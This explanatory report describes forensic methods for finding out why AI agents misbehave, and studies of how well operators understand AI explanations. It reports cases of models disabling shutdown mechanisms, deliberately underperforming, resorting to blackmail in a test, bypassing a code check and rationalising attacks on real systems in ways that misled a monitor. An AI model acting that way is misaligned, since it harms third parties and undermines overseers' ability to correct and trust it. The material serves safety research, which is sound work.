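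Several causes can act together. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling material cut this to 35%, a far bigger drop than from any other single edit. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers also removed several other possible reasons for the warning, such as the legal risk and the danger to investors.

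Some causes showed up only after the researchers removed stronger ones. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it produced a notable drop once several other reasons were gone. An engineer who removes one factor at a time, as Johnson's Debrief did, would miss such causes. If no single edit has much effect, the next step is to remove the most likely causes together and then put them back one by one.

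Kimi's explanations were a poor guide to which motives mattered most. It endorsed many at once, and the ethical concerns with the largest measured effect were not the ones it mentioned most. It also gave the warning far more often when writing to the board (88% of runs) than to a regulator (23%), even though the regulator could have acted on the ethical problem. This suggests that Kimi was responding partly to the recipient's financial stake in the company.

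### Cases that are hard to replay

When an engineer can't replay the live services that an agent used, a language model can invent their replies. The engineer should first run the unchanged case with these replies. If the agent no longer acts as it did, the invented replies have probably changed something important.

Long agent runs also make comparisons difficult. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* examines agents that try to click on parts of a web page that don't exist. The agents' valid and invalid clicks could come from different pages, tasks and stages of a run, so the researchers had no matched pairs to compare. They conclude that clean comparisons are rarely possible in realistic agent work.

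Rerunning an agent from the start may not reproduce rare behaviour. If an agent deletes a database in 1 run out of 500, there is a 94% chance that 30 reruns will contain no deletion. The engineer can instead restart the agent from several points in the original run. If it deletes the database in almost no runs restarted after step 40 but in half of those restarted after step 41, something at step 41 made the deletion likely. The engineer can then change what happened at that step and measure the effect, because deletions are now frequent enough for a drop to be visible.

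### Was it a mistake, or did the model know?

Singh and colleagues imagine a company that catches its coding agent putting a bug into the program that monitors the agent. The agent may have been confused, or it may have been trying to escape oversight. They use the term "model forensics" for the work of finding out which explanation is right.

Researchers in this field call a harmful action a mistake if the system caused the harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent. The difference affects which fix is suitable. A filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough for a confused agent, but an agent deliberately working against its users may look for a way around the filter.

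Many alarming actions have had less sinister causes than they first appeared to. In tests by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after receiving fake defamatory material about the company. The model seems to have taken the material for a manipulation attempt, and its training had taught it to ignore such attempts. Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, despite instructions to allow shutdown. The models stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test because it often read a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform.

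These causes are not always benign. Hopman and others found that Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail in one test fell from 86% to 18% when they removed an instruction to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals. The instruction clearly mattered, but blackmail in 18% of runs is still alarming. A model that behaves well after someone clarifies the rules may have misunderstood them before, or it may have understood them well enough and exploited the ambiguity. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the opposite worry, that researchers who go looking for bad behaviour can't tell how common it is in ordinary use.

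*Model Incrimination* describes a method for investigating such cases. The researchers first read the chain of thought for possible motives, then change the situation to see whether the model acts as it would if it had each motive. They accept a motive only when several independent experiments support it.

In one of six test cases, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for one type of coding error to a software library and then save a small file to the project. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the save. Kimi was supposed to fix them all first. In 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead, often after writing remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

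If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. But a model that thought a huge clean-up was outside its task might show the same pattern. So the researchers asked Kimi what someone else should do in that situation. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did. Together, these results are good evidence that Kimi took the shortcut to save effort.

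The researchers tested whether Kimi knew that the user would object to its shortcut by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow review would miss the shortcut and a broad one would catch it. If Kimi were hiding the shortcut, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly, but it didn't. The researchers therefore found no substantial evidence of misalignment.

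They are right not to treat this as proof of innocence. Kimi might have known that the user would object to the shortcut but been unwilling to cover it up, or failed to see that the narrow review would hide it. It might also have recognised the situation as a test. Anthropic faces the same problem in its own simulated deployments. It chose its main examples from runs in which the model did not mention being in an evaluation, but accepts that this falls far short of ruling out subtler awareness.

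A model may also have no single motive. One part of its computation could drive an action while another represents disapproval of it, in which case "did it know?" may have no clear answer. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies that describe models in such human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases deployment or regulatory decisions on them.

An operator who debriefed Kimi could therefore record that it took the shortcut to save effort, and that nobody has established whether it knew the user would object. The operator can still act on the first finding by having the project's server reject any work that fails the check, which should stop an agent that is only avoiding effort. Because Kimi may have known the user would object, the operator would also be wise to watch for attempts to get around the server.

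## A worked case: how Anthropic questioned its models after the 2026 intrusions

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to work out what its Claude models had known when they broke into real organisations' computer systems. The company could use nearly every method described so far, but it was still too trusting in its first answer.

The intrusions happened during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access, and it went on to attack real targets. Anthropic investigated three such incidents in depth, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The main question for a debriefing is why the models carried on when the evidence suggested that their targets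 were real.

### The July account and the September correction

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, found the three incidents the next day and published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30. The account includes a passage from Mythos 5's chain of thought in which the model wrote, early in its run, that publishing its malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that Claude had believed the systems were part of the exercise, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

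A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it suspected motivated reasoning. It listed several questions it had not yet answered, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real.

On September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic withdrew the July interpretation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The actions looked worse after closer investigation, whereas many other alarming actions have turned out to look less sinister.

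### Reading the reasoning

Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. In its written reasoning, it described tool results as part of a simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address whether the results were real in 27%. It clearly treated new evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

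To test this story, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result without the rest of the transcript and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about its situation during the run had kept it from doing so.

The gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias, though. The copies had to answer a direct question that the original run could ignore. The original run had also read a prompt that ruled out internet access, which is a fair reason to suspect a simulation at first. The research model is a better comparison because it spent a long stretch testing whether the internet was real. In its reasoning, it labelled 31% of the evidence from that stretch as real, while a separate copy labelled 66% that way.

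Anthropic also found five places where Mythos 5 responded to a sign that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work whether or not it was. These remarks look like indifference, but the model made none of them while considering a harmful action. The stated limit of this method is that a model may have doubts it doesn't write down.

### Asking follow-up questions

The runs that did the damage had ended, so Anthropic couldn't question the model during them. Instead, its researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question from a human and had the model continue from there. The answers show what the model would probably have said if somebody had interrupted it at that moment.

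This approach lets investigators ask the same question at many points in a run. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. Some 180 actions later the figure was about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package. Late in the run it jumped to about 40%, just after the software had condensed the earlier part of the transcript to save space. An operator who asked at only one of these points could have formed very different impressions of what the model believed, depending on which point they chose.

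The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. The company took this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with people. That may be right, but a promise of privacy also suggests that there is something to confess, and a model that tends to go along with its questioner might admit to possible harm for that reason.

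When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it then insisted that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Anthropic argues that when answers contradict each other like this, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. Another possibility is that the model had no settled belief to report and made up a suitable one each time.

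The research model was more forthcoming. Anthropic told the model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, then asked whether this was biased. In every answer, the model conceded at least partly that it was. It conceded this fully in 60% of answers, and in 28% it went on to conclude that the environment was real.

This was a leading question, however, and easy to agree with. Anthropic also asked several models about bias at set points in the three transcripts. Mythos 5 admitted it only about 23% of the time in its own transcript, so the question doesn't always lead to an admission. But two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, admitted it nearly every time, even though they hadn't written any of the transcripts. A model can therefore admit bias without any special knowledge of what went wrong.

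The research model's good answers also didn't reliably lead to good behaviour. When asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those 225 cases it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

The most revealing question for Opus 4.7 was about permission. It said that it was dealing with a real company in 89% of answers, and that it was authorised to access the system in 75%. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not. This follow-up question was leading, but an operator can check the answer by looking for a grant of permission in the prompt.

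Anthropic considers sensitivity to wording the most significant limitation of follow-up questions. For example, "What's going on?" often got a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

### Editing the transcript and running it again

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it stop. Anthropic tested this by changing the transcripts and counting what the models did next. In these tests, a Claude model made up the outside systems' replies.

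| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Cues that the internet is real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | One line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | Never took its original route; looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's limits, immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% of runs |
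| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | None, from the point where it had originally stopped | Stopped within ten turns in 5.5% |
| Research model | Inserted thought that the target is real | Stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the target is an established business | Engaged the target in 67%, compared with 69% unedited |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice from the target that access is not permitted | Engaged it in 23%, almost always only to read |
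| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator forbidding access | Engaged it in 0% |

The result in the first row is the strongest evidence against the July account. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the added cues raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without them. It stopped only when told outright that the target was real. The model's view of its surroundings evidently made some difference, but any remaining chance of a simulation seems to have been enough for it to continue.

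The reminders point to another cause. The model usually obeyed an instruction when it was fresh, but was less likely to obey it after a few turns of its own activity. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

Evidence that the company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behaviour, because the model already accepted that it was. The model had assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and evidence about permission did change its behaviour. An operator who explained all three incidents as "the models thought it was a simulation" would have chosen the wrong fix for this one.

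In July, the research model had seemed the most encouraging of the three because it stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. Anthropic had said this was the behaviour it most wanted to see, but warned against drawing conclusions from single cases. The reruns justified that warning. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten turns, it would stop within 100 turns about 43% of the time. If the stretches are not independent, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

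The same model's assigned target had shut down partway through, leaving it with an impossible task and no good way to end it. When the researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding the target gone. When they started runs from a later point, where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of them.

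These experiments have two stated limits. The inserted text and invented replies can't reproduce the original conditions perfectly. The reruns also start partway through, so a model may continue harmful behaviour because the transcript already contains some. Asking a model in a rerun whether its surroundings are real poses a further difficulty, because they are partly simulated and a model that says so is partly right.

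### Reading the activations

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. It used natural-language autoencoders, which are better suited to finding something missing from the text than to predicting the results of edits.

In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions contained a sign that it was real. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Activations resembled those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in comparable text.

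This is weak evidence of hidden doubt. The difference on the second measure is small, and the autoencoder may have detected that a web page looked real, whether or not the model had concluded that it was. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. Autoencoders can produce false output, and the template lens scores only single words.

In 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly described Mythos 5 as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the phrase may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. For the research model, Anthropic could at least compare answers. Such descriptions appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would stop and then continued, but did not appear reliably in answers in which it accepted that the target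 was real and stopped.

### How much the methods can bear

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, since trusting the chain of thought misled the company in July. Familiarity helps, because the ways a model's own account can mislead are now well known. But both methods depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, and the investigation had to find out whether it did. The edited reruns avoid this problem and changed the findings most, so they probably deserve more weight than the company gives them.

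Most of the percentages also depend on language models that sorted the outputs into categories. Anthropic's staff designed these graders and read many of the results, but couldn't check them all. The company is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect both conditions. The rise from 13% to 27% is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

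One of Anthropic's automated monitors made much the same mistake as the company's July report. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Without that reasoning in the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

None of this settles whether Mythos 5 knew what it was doing. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and says its researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. "Biased reasoning" reasonably describes the pattern in the model's text and actions, but it doesn't establish that the model held a true belief and suppressed it.

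### Outside checks

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents that Anthropic had disclosed by September, including an earlier one that the first search had missed. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet, so the account above is still Anthropic's assessment of its own models.

Two other METR publications from that autumn are easy to mistake for those findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. METR's November report is about how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and is separate from the investigation of the intrusions, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed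 up its own development?*

The best outside evidence comes from a different incident. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on when the model tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the institute later found the model kept attacking even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no part in the test. When asked whether continuing would cause harm, the model often acknowledged the risk and continued.

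Anthropic replayed that transcript too, and Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports the results. Adding a warning about real people to the model's notes before the attack began cut the share of runs in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. This supports the momentum explanation. It also makes the earlier experiment less reassuring, because the outright statement that stopped Mythos 5 came before the model had committed to the attack.

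### What an ordinary operator could copy

Most of the useful steps require only the transcript and continued access to the same version of the model.

| Step | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Show each piece of evidence to a fresh copy, on its own | Any operator |
| Ask the same question at several points in the run | Any operator who can restart from a saved transcript |
| Add a fact or an instruction, rerun and count | Any operator who can also replay or imitate the tools |
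| Insert a thought into the model's reasoning | The developer, or someone running an open-weight model; some services may allow it |
| Read activations | The developer, or someone running an open-weight model |
| Trace the behaviour to its training | Usually only the developer |

Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders from a supplier that the company has banned. The operator can show the supplier's page and the list of banned firms to a fresh copy of the agent and ask whether the supplier is on the list. If the copy spots the match easily, the agent probably had the information it needed but didn't use it. The operator can then restart the run twice, repeating the ban just before the order the first time and three steps earlier the second. If only the late reminder works, adding the same rule to the opening instructions probably won't fix the problem.

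A persuasive chain of thought misled both a monitor and the people who wrote the July report, so it would also be sensible to have one reviewer read the agent's actions without its reasoning, which takes almost no effort.

Operators cannot answer some questions themselves. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. The company now thinks it was a mistake to leave such exercises out of Mythos 5's training. A customer could never have discovered this by asking the model. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for outside investigators to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent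 root-cause investigations*.

Anthropic released the transcript from Mythos 5, so outsiders can read it and argue about it. But they would have trouble rerunning it on Anthropic's public models without special access, because the safeguards on those models respond to the instructions at the start of such a transcript.

Operators can also copy one of Anthropic's fixes. Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim turns out to be false, the model has to work out what else might be false, and it may conclude that the whole internet is fake. An instruction still applies whatever the model finds. Operators can check whether the new wording helps by rerunning the disputed case with each version.

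## Testing whether operators understand the system better

An explanation from a debriefing can pass every experimental test and still leave the operator no better at predicting what the system will do. The operator may have misread or forgotten the explanation, or learned something about one incident that doesn't apply to the next. Evaluating debriefings therefore requires testing the operators as well as the explanations.

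### Six measures and what each can miss

The ward supervisor who attended the session on the late blood sample now knows that the robot's map showed the main corridor as closed. Each question below tests a different part of what the supervisor may have learned.

| Measure | A question for the supervisor | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Here is a new delivery. Which route will the robot take? | Whether the answer was a guess, or came from a rule of thumb that will soon fail |
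| Predicting the effect of a change | If someone reopened the corridor on the map, would it still take the tunnel? | Anything the robot reacts to that nobody thought to change |
| Locating faults | Which of these recorded runs went wrong, and at what step? | Whether the person can predict the robot when it works properly |
| Describing the rule | How does the robot choose its route? | Knowledge that people can use but can't put into words |
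| Appropriate reliance | Would you accept this route or override it? | Whether a good decision came from understanding the robot or from knowing the hospital |
| Self-rated understanding | How well do you understand the robot, from 1 to 5? | Whether the person is right |

Forward simulation is the most direct test of an operator's mental model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation as predicting the system's behaviour on an altered case after seeing the original case, the decision and its explanation. In a harder version, people have to find a change that would reverse the decision. Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave 340 people both this harder version and forward simulation, using data on wines and mushrooms. People did worse at finding changes, probably because they had to reason backwards from the outcome.

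A fault-finding test needs a list of known faults to mark the answers against. Khanna and colleagues had such a list when they tested After-Action Review for AI, but a hospital would have to create one by asking its engineers to plant faults in recorded runs.

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Organisations often care about this most, but an operator can do it without understanding the system. A supervisor who hears that a lift has broken down will rightly reject a route that uses it, whatever they believe about the robot's planner.

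Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compare tests of how well people understand controllers that learn by trial and error. One test asks people to predict the controller's next action. It is easy to mark, but a controller may take hundreds of small actions on the way to a goal, so predicting one left turn shows very little. Researchers can also train several versions of the controller to pursue different goals and ask people which goal a given version has. This better tests whether people understand the controller's purpose, but it takes much more work. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend timing the answers, though they warn that response times are very noisy. They accept that ratings are useful for learning what people prefer, but object to relying on them alone, partly because the wording of a question can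 affect the ratings.

### How many correct predictions are enough?

Suppose the supervisor predicts the robot's route for 20 new deliveries, each with two possible answers, and gets 14 right. That sounds like a good score, but some people would reach it by tossing a coin. The chance of getting at least *k* of *n* two-way choices right by guessing is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

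A supervisor who was only guessing would get 14 or more out of 20 right about 6% of the time, and 15 or more about 2% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, a score of 15 is some evidence that the supervisor was not just guessing, and 14 falls slightly short. Neither percentage is the probability that this supervisor guessed.

The standard is also meant for a single test-taker. If 20 operators all guess, there is about a 34% chance that at least one of them will score 15 or more. A hospital that tests its whole staff and picks the best scorer should test that person again.

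A short test can also fail people who understand the robot fairly well. An operator who can correctly predict three-quarters of its choices will score at least 15 out of 20 only about 62% of the time. With 40 deliveries, 26 correct answers would meet the 5% standard, and the same operator would reach that score about 95% of the time.

The test should contain roughly equal numbers of deliveries by each route. If the robot took the corridor in 16 of the 20 deliveries, someone who always answered "corridor" would score 16. The test should also include some deliveries on which the robot chose badly. If a system usually makes the right decision, people can predict it well by working out the right decision themselves, without knowing anything about the system. For this reason, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used equal numbers of cases that their system had got right and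 wrong.

### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Most researchers who develop explanation methods score them by computer, estimating how accurately the explanations reflect what drove the system. They tend to assume that people will learn more from explanations with higher scores. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people recruited online, all of whom had at least a bachelor's degree.

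Participants looked at a series of jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The researchers had added a peak to each class A curve and a valley to each class B curve. The rest of each curve was random and had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to spot. Coloured shading, designed to look like the output of a feature-attribution method, showed which part of the curve had supposedly determined the AI's decision, but not which class the AI had chosen.

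The "AI" was a rule the researchers had written, so they knew the true explanation and could make the one they showed participants wrong by an exact amount. One group's shading matched the added peak or valley. For the other three groups, the researchers moved the shading sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Everyone practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

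| Explanation correctness | Participants | Average correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People given explanations that were 70% or 55% correct did clearly worse than people given fully correct ones, and not much better than chance. Reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made little further difference, and the study ruled out a drop in performance of ten percentage points or more. It could not settle whether small errors matter. The gap of about 6.6 points between the 100% and 85% groups may be due to chance, but the true gap could be as large as 15 points.

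Some participants worked out how to predict the AI and others didn't, which the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15. So worse explanations mostly reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. A hospital should therefore look at each operator's score, because a team average of 70% could mean that everyone half understands the robot, or that two people understand it well and three are guessing.

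Asking people to predict an AI's output and asking them to describe its rule can't safely replace each other, because some people do well on only one of these tests. Of the 23 high scorers on prediction who were shown fully correct explanations, 12 described the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, which is hard with abstract curves. Others may have learned to use the shading without understanding the rule. Conversely, 17 people in the 85% group described the right pattern, but only 8 of them predicted at least 16 curves correctly.

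People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their accuracy. Of the people given fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Of those given explanations that were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although the group's accuracy was barely better than a coin toss. Ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group given fully correct explanations, and even there only modestly (0.28 to 0.43).

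This experiment is well designed, but it has limits as a guide to debriefing. Every group got some explanation, so the results can't show whether a misleading explanation is worse than none. The simulated AI also followed a simple rule and never made a mistake. Finally, the shading stayed on the screen during the test, but an operator predicting a robot's next choice doesn't yet have an explanation of that choice, so a test after a debriefing should leave explanations out.

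### Earlier experiments on prediction

Hase and Bansal tested people under conditions closer to a debriefing. Their participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each student saw 16 of a model's decisions without explanations and then predicted its decisions on new cases. Next, the student saw the same 16 decisions with explanations and predicted again, but could not look back at the 16 decisions while predicting. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

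The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. In the forward-simulation test, students correctly predicted about 70% of decisions before seeing any explanations. Afterwards, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 5.7, depending on the kind of explanation, and none of these changes was clearly more than chance.

They found two clear improvements elsewhere. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data with both types of test combined. Explanations that compared a case with a typical example raised accuracy by 9.5 points when students had to predict the effect of a change. These improvements may be real, but the researchers made 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the 5% standard even if no explanation helped. The study could also easily have missed a useful gain of five points, because only about four people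 tried each kind of explanation on each dataset.

The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't predict which ones helped. A display that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve the students' predictions.

A much larger set of experiments tested models that people can read directly, which Rudin recommends using instead of explaining complex ones. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw how the formula worked and others saw only its answer. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment but gave the same prices in every version, so only the presentation differed.

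People who could see the two-fact formula were best at predicting its prices, which supports part of Rudin's case. But they didn't follow its advice more closely than other participants did, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The researchers also included apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which the formula's price was far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected these prices less than people who couldn't. An operator could therefore do well at forward simulation and still fail to correct a serious error.

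In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted an AI's decisions. The study shows some of the ways people misuse explanations. When the display showed how important each input was, some students ignored the inputs and learned patterns in the importance scores. One decided that a wine was type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" was more important than alcohol. But importance depends on the value of the input, so a rule like that will often fail. Another student found the scores confusing and stopped using them.

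When the display also showed which way each input pushed the decision, every student added up the bars on each side and picked the side with the larger total. That is a sensible way to read the chart, but students can get the right answer this way without knowing how the system treats wine. Hase and Bansal kept explanations of the test cases out of their forward-simulation test for this reason.

### Accepting advice that is wrong

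Predicting a system is useful mainly if it helps people decide when to rely on it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied this with an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. (Gagan Bansal led this study, and Mohit Bansal worked with Hase.) On three datasets, people did better with the AI's advice, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

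*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a similar result on two datasets. People made more accurate decisions when they saw the AI's prediction, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. The AI also made people more confident, though here their confidence matched their accuracy fairly well on average. Greater confidence is therefore not always a warning sign, but it is one when accuracy doesn't also improve.

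Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations had no significant effect on either comparison.

The team's success depended much more on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from experiments by Cabrera and others with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

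| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. If they are right, an experienced nurse may get more from an explanation of a patient's risk score than a new one, because the experienced nurse can tell when the explanation makes no medical sense. Their meta-analysis doesn't test this directly, and it measured people's decisions, not how well they understood the AI.

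### Supervising a convoy

Operators usually have other work to do while deciding whether to accept a system's advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) examined whether access to a system's reasons reduces complacency in people who are multitasking. They measured complacency mainly by how often people accepted bad suggestions.

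Participants guided three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages from a commander. Over three missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes. Six were wrong, which participants could tell from the commander's messages.

The first experiment had 60 participants in three equal groups. One group saw only the suggestions, another also saw the reason for each one, and the third saw the suggestions, the reasons, and how many hours old the information behind each reason was.

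| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Correct decisions, out of 18 | Trust, from 12 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 14.1 | 58.6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 | 54.4 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 14.7 | 61.6 |

When the system gave reasons for its suggestions, people accepted almost two-thirds fewer bad ones. They didn't reject many more good ones, so they weren't simply becoming suspicious of everything. But most of the benefit disappeared when the display also showed how old the information was. Wright and colleagues think this detail was ambiguous. It isn't obvious whether a six-hour-old report of danger should count for less than a one-hour-old one, and people who were already busy may have dealt with the uncertainty by accepting the suggestion.

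People who saw the reason alone made the fewest bad acceptances but also gave the lowest average trust score, although it was not clearly lower than the score from people who saw no reason. An organisation that chose its display by operators' trust ratings would have ranked the most useful one last.

In the second experiment, participants could also see possible dangers on the alternative route. The system's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The reasons may have helped in the first experiment partly because they supplied facts that participants couldn't get otherwise.

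The participants in the first experiment were students and local residents, not soldiers, and they saw the reasons while they were still choosing a route. The results support giving operators short, clear reasons during a mission, but don't show whether giving them the same reasons afterwards would help on the next mission.

Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that experienced programmers who supervise coding agents treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Experts also rely on AI too much when a task is slightly outside their field, such as writing code in an unfamiliar language.

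### Explanations from a language model

Operators increasingly get explanations from language models, which can turn technical charts into plain English. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw charts explaining an AI's decisions, with or without an explanation written by a language model. With the written explanation, they felt they understood the AI significantly better and trusted it significantly more. People whose sense of understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust in the AI.

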